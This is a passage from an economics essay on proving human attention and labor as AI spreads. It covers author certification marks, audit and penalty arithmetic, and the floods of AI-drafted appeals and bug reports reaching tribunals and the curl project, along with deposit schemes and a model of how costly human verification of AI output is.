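Authors' organizations have also started to offer ways to show that a person wrote a book. In the United States, the Authors Guild licenses a "Human Authored" mark for books whose text contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, the mark is free for members and costs others $10 a title. The company Veriff checks the identity of non-members, and every author signs a declaration.

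The Authors Guild doesn't vet the book, because it knows of no reliable test for AI-generated text. Lit Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* says authors submit their work for third-party verification, but the FAQ describes only an identity check. The Guild limits how many new titles an author can register each year and asks readers to report misuse. An author who lies breaches a contract, infringes a trademark and may be committing fraud. The mark therefore proves that an identified person has accepted responsibility for a claim about the book.

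Lit Hub reports that more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026. Dillon (2026), in *Human Authored*, counts over 1,400 authors and 2,000 books in the first six months of the British scheme. The Canadian scheme, which began in November 2026, admits only members of the Writers' Union of Canada and relies on what the union's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls a "legal declaration" by the author.

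The Guild defends self-certification by pointing out that publishers already rely on authors' promises that their work is original. But anyone who finds the source of a plagiarized passage can expose the plagiarist, whereas an AI-written passage may have no source to find. One of the organizers of the Canadian scheme complains in The Book (and Bird) Room's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026) that critics focus on absolute proof. He is right that a label can deter cheats without absolute proof, but only if some cheats get caught.

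Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes a certificate that involves looking at the work. The organization works with publishers and briefly reviews how the author created the book and the manuscript's history, along with what it calls "signature analysis." A series of drafts is better evidence of attention than a signed form, although a cheat could, with some extra effort, have an AI write the drafts too.

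Enforcement is the expensive part, since the Guild says that monitoring and legal action can easily cost six figures. Even if the Guild had collected the $10 fee for all 5,000 titles, the $50,000 would cover at most half of that. A $10 fee is trivial for a book that sells thousands of copies, but it would raise the cost of a $20 review by half, so a review firm would have to certify its whole service and let someone check a sample.

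### Records of time and reasoning

The cheapest evidence to check is a computer log. It might record that an insurance adjuster opened a claim file at 10:02, enlarged the photographs at 10:09 and entered her decision at 10:31. Software collects this for almost nothing, and a regulator can ask to see it.

Logs are better evidence of inattention than of attention. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but an adjuster may leave one open for half an hour without reading it. If the firm rejects reviews shorter than twenty minutes, she can keep the file open until the minimum has passed. The firm can also edit its own logs unless an outsider keeps a copy.

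Written reasons used to be stronger evidence that a person had read the file, because inventing a convincing explanation took nearly as much work as reading it. Now an AI can write the explanation instead.

A supervisor could instead phone her right after a review and ask what the second photograph showed. A five-minute call costs $6.67 in wages if the supervisor also earns $40 an hour, or about 33 cents a review if the firm calls after one review in twenty. She could still read the answers off another screen, but she would have to do it quickly.

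The firm could also plant test files. In one, the AI's summary might leave out a photograph of a burst pipe, so that an adjuster who reads only the summary gets the case wrong. Each test file takes $20 of her time, so planting one for every fifty real files would add 40 cents to the cost of each real file. Test files catch adjusters who trust the summary, but not those who give all the photographs to a better AI.

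### Random audits and penalties

None of these checks has to cover every review, provided that failing one is costly enough. Suppose a firm saves g by faking a review. An auditor examines a random share p of reviews and always recognizes a fake, and the firm then pays a penalty F. On average, a fake earns the firm

g − pF

Faking stops paying when this is zero or less, so the condition for honesty is

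pF ≥ g, or F ≥ g/p

With a saving of $19.80 and an audit rate of 1%, the penalty must be at least $1,980.

The penalty needed is the same if the firm fakes every review until an audit catches it, which takes 100 reviews on average and saves the firm $1,980. Losing a contract can serve as the penalty instead of a fine. If the firm earns $5 on each honest review, the prospect of losing about 400 future reviews is enough to keep it honest.

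The table applies the condition to prices from earlier in the running example.

| Who does the review | Saving from a fake | Penalty if 1% are audited | Penalty if 10% are audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjuster today | $19.80 | $1,980 | $198 |
| Adjuster after 3 years | $21.22 | $2,122 | $212 |
| Adjuster after 20 years | $29.72 | $2,972 | $297 |
| Adjuster, if displaced workers push the cost down to $6.67 | $6.67 | $667 | $67 |
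| Licensed engineer today | $74.80 | $7,480 | $748 |

Someone who cheats saves the difference between human and AI costs, so the penalty has to rise as that difference widens. The required penalty depends on the difference in dollars rather than the ratio, so it rises by only 7% in three years. AI checks are already so cheap that almost any further widening has to come from a rise in the cost of human time, which also makes the auditor more expensive.

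If each audit takes another half hour of an adjuster's time, auditing 1% of reviews adds 20 cents to the average cost of a review, while auditing 10% adds $2. Rare audits with large penalties are therefore cheaper, but a penalty only deters up to the amount the offender can pay. The threat of a $1,980 penalty will not deter a freelancer with only $500 to lose, so the firm would have to audit about 4% of her files.

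Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose they catch only half of all fakes and wrongly judge one honest review in twenty to be fake. At a 1% audit rate, the penalty must then be $4,400, and an honest adjuster loses an average of $2.20 per review to false accusations, so she will want higher pay or another job. Good records matter mainly because they reduce both kinds of mistake.

McGurk and Khachaturov state a related condition for a label such as "human-made" to be credible:

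c_A > π > c_H

Here π is the premium buyers pay for the label, c_A is what it costs an AI producer to claim the label falsely, including legal risk, and c_H is what it costs a human producer to document that the label is true. The paper predicts that π will rise as AI output floods the market and c_A will fall as imitation improves, unless verification keeps up.

Their condition covers a firm that never meant to hire an adjuster. If AI checks sell openly for 20 cents and human reviews for $25, such a firm gains $24.80 each time it sells an AI check as a human review. At a 1% audit rate, deterring it takes a penalty of $2,480, which is $500 more than for a firm that has adjusters and is tempted to leave them idle. But the condition leaves out the cost of the human work. An honest firm has to pay its adjuster, which leaves only about $5 of the $24.80 for documentation.

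### A professional's signature

The oldest method is to have a named professional sign the work. An engineer's report, for example, reaches the policyholder with the engineer's name and license number on it. Usually nobody checks how she wrote it. If the report turns out to be wrong, a court can order her to pay and a licensing board can take away her license.

A signature is good evidence that someone is accountable for a decision, but poor evidence that they paid attention to it. One Cigna doctor signed 121,000 refusals of insurance claims in two months. McGurk and Khachaturov call the main danger "liability laundering," in which a person signs for work that she did not do.

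Whether the engineer reads the file depends on the same arithmetic as an audit, except that she is caught when somebody notices a mistake rather than when an auditor checks. Signing an AI's draft unread saves her about $75. If one unread report in 100 leads to a successful claim against her, the damages have to average $7,500 before reading saves her money. If the AI improves until only one in 10,000 does, they have to average $750,000. Better AI therefore weakens liability as a reason to read, even though the engineer is just as liable as before.

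A policyholder who wants the engineer's own judgment, and not just a correct report, would need audits as well.

### Verification as labor infrastructure

McGurk and Khachaturov look at these methods from the worker's side. A verifier has to check something different for each of their three kinds of human-presence labor, and an iris scan can't establish any of it. For a therapist, the verifier has to check whether she took a meaningful part in the conversation; for a potter, whether the claim about who made the bowl is credible; and for an engineer, who bears the legal and professional risk.

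One prediction is that income and bargaining power in an economy full of AI will form a barbell. At one end, the owners of AI infrastructure will collect a growing share. At the other, a small group of workers will charge high prices because buyers can verify that a person did the work. Routine knowledge work, in the middle, will lose value because AI supplies a good-enough substitute. The prediction is not about the number of jobs. A paralegal might keep her job and get twice as much done with AI, yet find it harder to ask for a raise because so many others can now do the same.

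If only workers who can prove their presence earn the higher price, whoever runs the verification controls who can earn it. An adjuster might build up five years of verified reviews on one platform and lose them when she leaves. The platform could then keep most of the extra that customers pay for a human. McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want governments to treat verification as labor infrastructure, with records that workers can take with them, outside audits of any system that scores how "human" someone's work is, and a say for workers in the rules.

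They also propose a test, called constitutive human presence, for work that people do with AI. Work passes if a person's judgment, attention or accountability was part of what the customer was buying. An adjuster who lets software sort the documents but makes the decision herself would pass, while one who only signs the software's decision would fail, even if she spent more time at her desk.

McGurk and Khachaturov rate the loss of value in the middle as plausible but not directly demonstrated, and the effect of verification on bargaining power as under-tested. One historical objection is that factories mostly ruined skilled artisans instead of making them sought after. They reply that AI also competes in goods that people value for who made them, where an abundance of imitations could make the real thing scarce, but they concede that the well-paid end may have room for few workers. If labor's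 share of income falls, the customers for that work will mostly be rich people and institutions that need someone accountable.

The case for verification can hold without the barbell, but it needs buyers who will pay extra for a person. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, buyers of computer games did not pay measurably more. The case is stronger for accountability, because a law may require a licensed human whatever customers prefer.

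Proof of presence also doesn't make a worker scarce. If every former bookkeeper can get a free, portable certificate, buyers can trust all of them, and competition among them may lower the price of a verified review. That would help policyholders, but it wouldn't give workers the bargaining power that McGurk and Khachaturov hope for.

### Privacy, surveillance and missing documents

Proof burdens the people who have to provide it. Torpey lists several rulings against World. In 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive." In 2025 a Kenyan court ordered the deletion of biometric data because the project had offered people cryptocurrency in return for their consent, and the Philippine regulator objected to such payments too.

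World now keeps the image the Orb takes on the user's phone, and Zoom says it receives no data from the check. These measures address some of the worry about storage, but not the worry about consent. Some financial firms plan to keep Orbs in their offices, and an employee whose boss asks for an eye scan may not feel free to refuse.

Proving attention is more intrusive than proving identity because the evidence is a record of how someone works. McGurk and Khachaturov warn that continuous monitoring would protect authenticity only by tightening managers' control. They would keep the smallest record that supports the claim and rule out any monitoring of emotions. But a smaller record makes fakes harder to recognize, which calls for more audits or larger penalties. Audits can still be less intrusive than continuous monitoring, since an adjuster questioned after one review in twenty is left alone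 for the other nineteen.

Some people can't provide the proof at all, since a document check excludes anyone without a document. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but its strongest proof still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that the company is shrinking in most of its markets to concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Customers face such checks too. Kimery (2026), in *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale*, describes digital identity verification as central to reaching American public services online.

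Adler and colleagues would let people choose among several issuers, so that someone without a passport could, for example, have people who know her vouch for her. But each additional issuer weakens the limit of one credential per person. If five issuers don't compare their records, one adjuster can hold five credentials, which raises a cap of sixteen reviews a day to eighty.

McGurk and Khachaturov add that informal, migrant and care workers may be least able to afford certification, although their work depends most on a person being there. A home carer paid in cash can spend eight hours with a patient and have no record of it that a stranger would accept.

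## What happens when AI agents send more requests than people can read

A policyholder who wanted to contest a refused claim used to have to find the policy, work out which clause the insurer had relied on, and write a letter. If that took two hours and he valued his time at $40 an hour, the appeal took $80 worth of his time. For a $600 claim, it was worth writing only if he thought his chance of winning was better than about 13%. If an AI agent writes the letter for 20 cents, the appeal is worth sending if the chance is better than 1 in 3,000.

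The effort of writing an appeal kept the number of appeals down and was a sign that the writer probably believed in it. Both effects disappear when an agent does the writing, but an adjuster still needs half an hour to read the file, which costs the insurer $20. An appeal with a 1% chance of success is worth $6 on average to the sender and costs the insurer more than three times as much to read.

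Effort was a crude filter, though, because it also stopped people with good cases who were ill, wrote badly or had no free time.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best measurements of what readers lose come from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the internal records of Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. That period includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the launch of the site's own tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

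Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how well each proposal fitted its job, using nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the applicant had read the post's details, and these counted double. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same person got zero on all five. For most applications, click records also showed how long the applicant took to apply after opening the post.

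Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal usually tailored it better to the job, and effort predicted whether those hired would complete the job successfully. Employers were willing to pay more for this sign of effort. A tailoring score one standard deviation higher raised an applicant's chance of being hired as much as a price cut of about $26, when the average asking price was $149. In the last four months of the sample, the same difference in score was worth about $15 and no longer predicted whether the job would go well. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took less time scored higher.

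The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Employers seriously considered about 17 of them, up from 12, so most of the extra applications got no serious attention. Comparing two periods cannot show how much of the increase in applications AI caused, and the later period also had more newcomers to the site.

Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of losing the signal by building a model of the market before ChatGPT and removing the written proposals from it. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because applicants could compete only on price and their record. Employers were no worse off overall, because lower wages made up for weaker hires. The simulation is an extreme case in which proposals carry no information.

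Other research finds less uniform effects. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site and found that access to the tool made employers more likely to contact an applicant, and that weaker writers' letters improved most. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved cover letters but did not bring more interviews, and recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can make strong and weak applicants harder or easier to tell apart, depending on who gains most from using it.

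An insurer depends less on the letter than these employers did, because it can look at the photographs of the floor. But someone has to open the file to see them, and a well-written letter no longer helps the insurer decide which files to open first.

### How a small increase becomes a long wait

Suppose an appeals office can decide 100 cases a day. The standard single-server model treats the office as one clerk who takes cases in order of arrival. Appeals arrive independently at a steady average rate, the time per case varies randomly (with an exponential distribution), and nobody gives up waiting. If μ is the number of cases the office can decide in a day and λ is the number that arrive, the average time from arrival to decision, in days, is

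W = 1/(μ − λ)

The formula holds only when λ is smaller than μ.

| Appeals per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 150 | grows without limit | 50 more every day |

When appeals rise 24%, from 80 a day to 99, the average case takes 20 times as long, because the office has almost no idle time left to catch up after a busy morning. A little extra capacity helps a lot at that point. If the office could decide 104 cases a day instead of 100, the average time would fall from a day to a fifth of a day.

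At 150 appeals a day, such small improvements no longer help. After a year of 250 working days, the office is 12,500 cases behind and a new appeal waits 125 working days. The office needs 50% more staff to keep the backlog from growing. If sending an appeal costs 20 cents, faster processing may also attract more appeals.

### Tribunals and insurers

Figures from Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, resemble the lower rows of the table. Its *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 applications in the ten months to the end of April 2026, just 36 fewer than in the whole of the previous financial year, which had been the busiest ever. Until around 2023, the Commission received a little over 30,000 a year, according to Dynamic Business. In QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026), the Commission's president,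 Justice Adam Hatcher, says its workload has grown 75% over three years and it must cut its budget by about 11%.

Hatcher gave ChatGPT a partly invented story about being dismissed, and in under ten minutes he had an application ready to file and an estimate that he could expect $15,000 to $40,000. He told a lawyers' association that "the only reasonable inference" is that AI is the main cause of the growth, iTnews reports in *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*.

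The Commission's own research supports a weaker conclusion, that AI probably explains much of the growth in its workload but not all of it. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) describes the Commission's preliminary findings, which suggest that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal and related cases use AI. If workload has grown by 70%, about 41% of the current workload is new. AI could explain all of that new work only if almost none of the applicants who used it would have applied without it, but some surely would have, with worse applications. The Commission's statement also lists causes unrelated to AI, including about 1,400 extra rulings that followed from a single court decision.

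Some of the new applicants may have good cases. Wolters Kluwer (2026) summarizes Commission material describing AI as lowering the administrative and emotional barriers that used to make people give up before applying. A tribunal that measures only its backlog would count a wronged employee's application as part of the problem.

In Britain, individuals filed 28% more employment claims in April to June 2026 than a year earlier, while tribunals closed 6% fewer cases. *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026) reports the resulting backlog. If the same changes happened at an office that receives 80 appeals a day and can decide 100, it would receive 102 and decide 94, so its backlog would grow by eight cases a day.

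Longer filings could explain why both numbers worsened. Judges warn that AI makes claims more complex as well as more numerous, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*, but EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) notes that they describe their evidence as anecdotal. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) finds rising caseloads across much of British administrative justice, including at ombudsmen, and treats AI's role as an open question. In Australia's Federal Court, cases involving people without lawyers rose from 477 to 861 in a year, but EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures do not link the rise to AI.

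Appeals to health insurers have more room to grow because so few patients used to file them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal refusals made through its PXDX system. Fight Health Insurance, a free website by the software engineer Holden Karau, now drafts an appeal from a patient's refusal letter. If such tools raised the share to 25%, 300,000 refusals would lead to 75,000 appeals instead of 15,000.

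More appeals could make careless refusals less profitable. Cigna expected to save about $135 for each nerve test it refused. If every appeal required a $200 review, appeals would cost the company an average of $10 per refusal at the old appeal rate of 5% and $50 at the new rate of 25%. The reviews would cancel the saving if about two thirds of patients appealed, or fewer if some appeals succeeded. But an insurer could use another AI to answer the appeals, in which case the extra letters would cost it almost nothing.

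### Bug reports that are worth reading

Volunteers and small teams maintain much of the software that the internet depends on, and they have already been through several stages of this overload. For example, curl, a free program for transferring data, had a bug bounty that paid people for reporting security flaws. During 2025, it received large numbers of AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), an article on the Russian site Linux.org.ru. The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

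The junk reports to curl had stopped by April, when its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the new situation in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Almost every report now involved AI, 15% to 16% identified real vulnerabilities, and reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025. Compared with the worst period, the team was learning of about six times as many vulnerabilities from twice as many reports. Each hour of reading revealed far more vulnerabilities, but the team still had to find time to read the reports. By May, Stenberg was working more than he ever had (post quoted in Willison, 2026), and in July the project accepted no vulnerability reports.

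The problem continued after the break, with about ten reports a day arriving over one weekend in October and the days after it. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that people should now post less serious vulnerabilities publicly, where anyone can help assess them. This adds readers rather than reducing the number of reports. It suits a program whose code is already public, but an insurer can't post a policyholder's file for strangers to assess.

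On November 5, 2026, the curl project received a single automated email from Anthropic reporting 45 vulnerabilities, found in a scan the project had signed up for (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). By November 14, the team had confirmed five and considered almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's weekly email of that date. The queue model assumes that requests arrive independently, so it understates the waiting time when one agent can send 45 at once.

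It is hard to say what ending the bounty achieved, because AI tools improved in the same months. The later reports show that many people will look for flaws without a cash reward once looking takes little effort. Other programs have stopped paying too. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking submissions in 2026. It had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne, which runs the fund, said AI had upset the balance between the two. The programming platform Node.js then lost its own bounty, which the fund had financed, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Paying for discoveries made sense when they were scarce, but the shortage now is of maintainers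 who can judge a report and repair the code.

### Making the sender risk something

Junk email raised the same problem decades ago. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message. Ten seconds of computing wouldn't bother someone writing to a friend, but a million messages would keep one computer busy for almost four months. The idea would do little for the adjuster today, because AI agents have plenty of computing power. A puzzle expensive enough to deter them would waste several dollars' worth of computing without paying anyone to read.

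Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a payment instead in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006). A stranger who wants to reach you has to put up a sum that you choose, called an attention bond. You read the message and then decide whether to keep the money or return it. A sender who expects you to welcome the message risks little. The bond also moves the work of sorting to the sender, who already knows what the message contains.

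An insurer or a tribunal could ask for a refundable deposit on the same principle. Suppose a claimant must deposit $20 to appeal and gets it back if he wins. The table compares this deposit with a nonrefundable $20 fee, assuming the claimant cares only about the money and pays almost nothing to write the appeal.

| Average result of appealing a $600 refusal | 2% chance of winning | 30% chance of winning |
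|---|---|---|
| No charge | gains $12.00 | gains $180.00 |
| $20 fee | loses $8.00 | gains $160.00 |
| $20 deposit, returned on success | loses $7.60 | gains $166.00 |

The first sender might be a company that contests every refusal it can find. With a $20 deposit, each appeal still brings in $12 on average, but the company loses an average of $19.60 of the deposit. On 1,000 appeals, it would have to put up $20,000 and would lose $7,600 overall, whereas without deposits it would gain $12,000. It would do better to run a 20-cent AI check on each case first and file only the promising ones. The claimant with a 30% chance of winning should still appeal if he has $20 for the deposit.

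Fees and deposits deter almost the same people. Replacing the fee with a deposit lowers the break-even chance of winning only from one in 30 to one in 31. The main difference is that, with a deposit, someone the insurer wrongly refused doesn't pay to have the mistake corrected.

A deposit has to grow with the amount at stake. If an AI tells a dismissed worker to expect $15,000, even a 2% chance of winning is worth $300, and it would take a deposit of about $306 to deter him. Many people with strong cases could not raise that much.

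The owner of an inbox can keep a bond because the attention is his own and he has no duty to read a stranger's message. But an insurer that kept the deposits would gain $20 from every appeal it rejected, on top of the $600 it already saves, so the deposits would have to go to somebody else, such as an independent ombudsman. It would also be fairer to return them to everyone with an arguable case, as the owner of an inbox might do for a message that was worth reading but didn't persuade him. A claimant with a 30% chance of winning would then risk very little, although the reviewer would also have to decide whether each failed appeal was arguable.

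For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI charges $100 per submission, but waives the fee for a paper if none of its authors appears on any other submission. The money goes to supporting reviewers, according to IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025). If three reviewers spend four hours each on a paper, and their time is worth $40 an hour, the fee covers about a fifth of the cost. The fee is also small compared with the career benefits a publication can bring, so it may pay for better reviewing without deterring many authors. The waiver spares a student with one paper, but a laboratory could also avoid the fee on ten papers by listing a different author on each.

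### Limits, sorting and waiting

Limiting how many submissions each person can make avoids charging anyone. In October 2026, curl cut the number of code changes each contributor may have waiting for review to two, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24. The limit applies whether or not contributors use AI, so nobody has to prove how they wrote their code. It does require a way to stop one person from opening ten accounts, which personhood credentials could provide. But a limit per person would not stop a company from filing appeals for 10,000 real policyholders, since each of them would have filed only once.

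Some institutions ask senders to disclose that they used AI. *President's statement* (Hatcher, 2026) proposed such a rule for documents sent to the Fair Work Commission. A similar question on curl's form got honest answers for only three or four reports. Even an honest answer is little help in judging whether a claim is good, because the same chatbot can produce strong cases and hopeless ones.

AI can also do some of the reading. At 150 appeals a day, the office has to dispose of more than 50 without a person to keep up. Suppose one in five of the appealed refusals is wrong, and an AI finds and pays all of these at once. That leaves 120 appeals, still 20 too many. To close the gap, the AI would have to reject some appeals itself, and the people it rejected by mistake would be the ones who most needed a person to look. If a deposit deterred 30 hopeless appeals instead, people would have 90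 a day left to decide, and the office would decide the average case in a tenth of a day.

The Fair Work Commission is trying AI for narrower tasks. It is developing a tool that checks workplace agreements for missing or doubtful terms before staff review them, and a member of the Commission will still make the decision. It is also involving staff earlier in disputes. In one trial, experienced staff try to contact both sides within 14 days and settle informally, and early results suggest that many cases can end quickly this way. A phone call can reveal within minutes that the applicant wants an apology or a reference, which a long AI-written argument may never mention.

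An office that does none of these things still rations attention by making people wait. Waiting used to deter some weak claims. It hardly affects an agent, which can file 1,000 appeals and check once a day for answers, but a family with a rotting kitchen floor may settle for $200 rather than wait. A long queue can therefore make people with good claims give up while the mass filer keeps waiting.

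Queues also tempt people to claim that their case is urgent. British tribunals can grant interim relief, an early order that keeps a dismissed employee's pay going until the full hearing. Dino (2026) reports in *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* that new guidance stresses how hard it is to qualify. If every agent learns to ask for urgent treatment, judges have to spend time deciding which cases should get it.

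### Agents that hire people

AI agents can also hire people for errands and other tasks through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. Listings that Reece Rogers described in Wired that month offered $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it, and $110 for delivering flowers to an AI company. The site was new and attracting a lot of publicity, so these offers are weak evidence of what such work will usually pay.

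The policyholder's agent might pay a local plumber $30 to visit the kitchen and photograph the broken joint. A clear picture would be better evidence than another ten pages of argument, and if it spared the adjuster fifteen minutes, it would save the insurer $10. The agent could also pay a stranger $20 to read the refusal letter, but the stranger can't reverse the decision. The agent needs half an hour from someone at the insurer for that, and as long as appeals are free, it will ask whenever the expected gain exceeds a few cents.

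## How much human checking of AI a firm will buy

An appeal makes the insurer look at a refusal again. The insurer could also have adjusters check refusals before anyone complains, but it will pay for that only if the mistakes they catch would have cost it more than the adjusters' time.

Suppose a $20 review catches 80% of wrong refusals, and each wrong refusal costs the claimant $600. If a share e of refusals is wrong, reviewing one refusal prevents an average loss of 0.8 × $600 × e, or $480e. Reviewing every refusal therefore pays for society once more than about 4.2% are wrong. In general, the break-even error rate is

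e* = C/(dH)

where C is the cost of a review, d is the share of errors it catches and H is the loss from each error.

The insurer loses much less, because it keeps $600 whenever it wrongly refuses a claim. If penalties, complaints and lost customers cost it an average of $630 per wrong refusal, it ends up $30 worse off. A review is then worth only $24e to the insurer, and reviewing every refusal pays only if more than 83% are wrong. Even if half the refusals were wrong, the insurer would lose money by checking them all.

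(The 4.2% figure counts the claimant's $600 in full and ignores the insurer's matching gain, because the insurer had no right to the money. Someone who counted both would include only further harm, such as a floor that rots because the family can't afford to repair it.)

### Two costs and four kinds of work

Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the whole economy on the difference between what AI can do and what people can afford to check. In their model, the cost of automating a task is

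c_A = h/(K × A)

Here h is the complexity of the task, K is computing power and A is the knowledge that the AI can draw on, including a firm's private data. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H = w × t/S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and S is her experience.

Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating the task but doesn't lower the cost of having a person check it. The cost of checking depends heavily on t, the time until the outcome is known, which is milliseconds for a programming error and years for a bad investment. Catalini and colleagues count this wait as a cost because the checker remains answerable until it ends, and they assume that experience shortens it by helping her foresee the outcome. This may overstate the cost of slow cases, since an adjuster who answers for a decision for two years isn't paid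 two years' wages for it.

A firm automates a task if c_A is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. It checks the result if c_H is below its verification budget, the most it will pay for a check. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone, such as copying a plumber's invoice into a form | Runaway risk zone, such as a long-term investment plan |
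| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human artisan zone, such as restoring an antique table | Pure tacit zone, such as guessing whether a new manager will earn her team's trust |

The verifiable share is the fraction of all tasks that fall in the safe industrial zone. It grows when AI learns to do tasks that people can check, and shrinks when checkers become scarcer.

The kitchen-floor claim's classification depends on the insurer's budget. If 5% of refusals are wrong, a $20 review is worth $24 to society but only $1.20 to the insurer. The insurer could afford the review if it bore the claimant's whole loss, but it bears only $30, so the claim falls in the runaway risk zone.

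Firms automate such work anyway because they keep the savings while others bear most of the harm. If an adjuster takes half an hour to decide a claim, which costs the insurer $20, and an AI does it for 20 cents, the insurer saves $19.80. Having an adjuster review every decision would use up that saving.

Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the bad output looks like good output when it arrives. They measure it as

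X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of AI work, s is the share that people verify and τ is the degree to which the AI does what people intend. If an insurer's AI refuses 10,000 claims, 5% of them wrongly, and adjusters check a tenth, about 450 wrong refusals go out unchecked. The insurer's records show them as 450 completed decisions.

### What liability changes

The insurer spends more on checking when it has to pay more for mistakes. In the table, only one wrong refusal in ten is discovered, and the rest cost the insurer nothing.

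| Insurer's average net loss per wrong refusal | Total it must pay for each one that comes to light | Error rate above which reviewing every refusal pays |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $6,300 | 83% |
| $100 | $7,000 | 25% |
| $300 | $9,000 | 8.3% |
| $600 | $12,000 | 4.2% |

The payments are large because the first $6,000 only offsets what the insurer gains from ten wrong refusals. A regulator that doubled the detection rate could halve the payments.

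Catalini and colleagues find that a firm's best budget for checking also rises with the amount of AI work it does, and falls as its AI gets better at doing what people intend. They expect experts to keep checking AI in fields such as health care, finance and defense, where mistakes are expensive for the firm. They think firms in other fields will tend to do without expert checkers. If liability is strict enough, software companies may stop selling AI agents and instead sell results, with a promise to pay when the results are wrong. Companies with enough money to back that promise could then hire most of the best checkers.

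However, liability gives a firm a reason to prevent mistakes by any means, including AI checks. Suppose a 20-cent AI check catches half of all wrong refusals. The insurer that bears $30 per wrong refusal would save money by using it once more than 1.3% of refusals are wrong. For an insurer that bears $600, the threshold is 0.07%. If 5% of refusals are wrong at first, about 2.6% of those that remain after the AI check are wrong. Human review of every remaining refusal would pay for itself only if at least 4.2% were wrong, so even a fully liable insurer might stop after the AI check.

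### Where the next reviewers come from

Catalini and colleagues give two reasons why human checking may deteriorate as the need for it grows. They call the first the missing junior loop. People learn to recognize a bad decision by making many ordinary ones, and AI is taking over the ordinary ones. In their simplified model, experience settles at

S* = (T + P)/d

where T is the share of time that people spend on routine work, P is the share they spend on simulated practice and d is the rate at which experience goes out of date.

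Suppose a tenth of an adjuster's experience goes out of date each year. If she spends 80% of her time on routine claims and none on practice, her experience levels off at the equivalent of eight years. If AI takes over three quarters of that work, it levels off at two years, and verification costs four times as much at the same wage.

This result depends on a fixed wage. Elsewhere, Catalini and colleagues assume that experts' pay rises faster than their speed, which they call verification cost disease. A less experienced workforce would then cost less per check, but would presumably miss more errors.

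They cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly replaces people's work, while employment held steady or grew where it mostly assists them. Catalini told Murray in *Seeing real value from AI* that "the ladder is breaking." The employment figures show that fewer young people are getting these jobs, but it will take years to learn whether this leads to fewer experts.

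Practice could replace some of the lost work. A trainee adjuster could decide 40 old claims a week and immediately learn which pipes had really burst, which she might never find out on the job. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) suggests that AI could compress years of experience into months in this way. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because a firm that can simulate a task perfectly can also train an AI to do it.

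Their second reason is the codifier's curse, in which the adjuster's expertise loses value as she uses it. Whenever she corrects a refusal, her correction becomes an example the AI can learn from. She could decline to provide such examples, but another adjuster would accept the pay and provide them.

The curse reduces both the number of reviewers and the need for them, so it does not by itself cause a shortage. A shortage could develop if the AI learns the common corrections but rare cases still need a person. An insurer might then have work for only three experienced adjusters and no junior jobs in which to train their replacements.

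### Approving without reading

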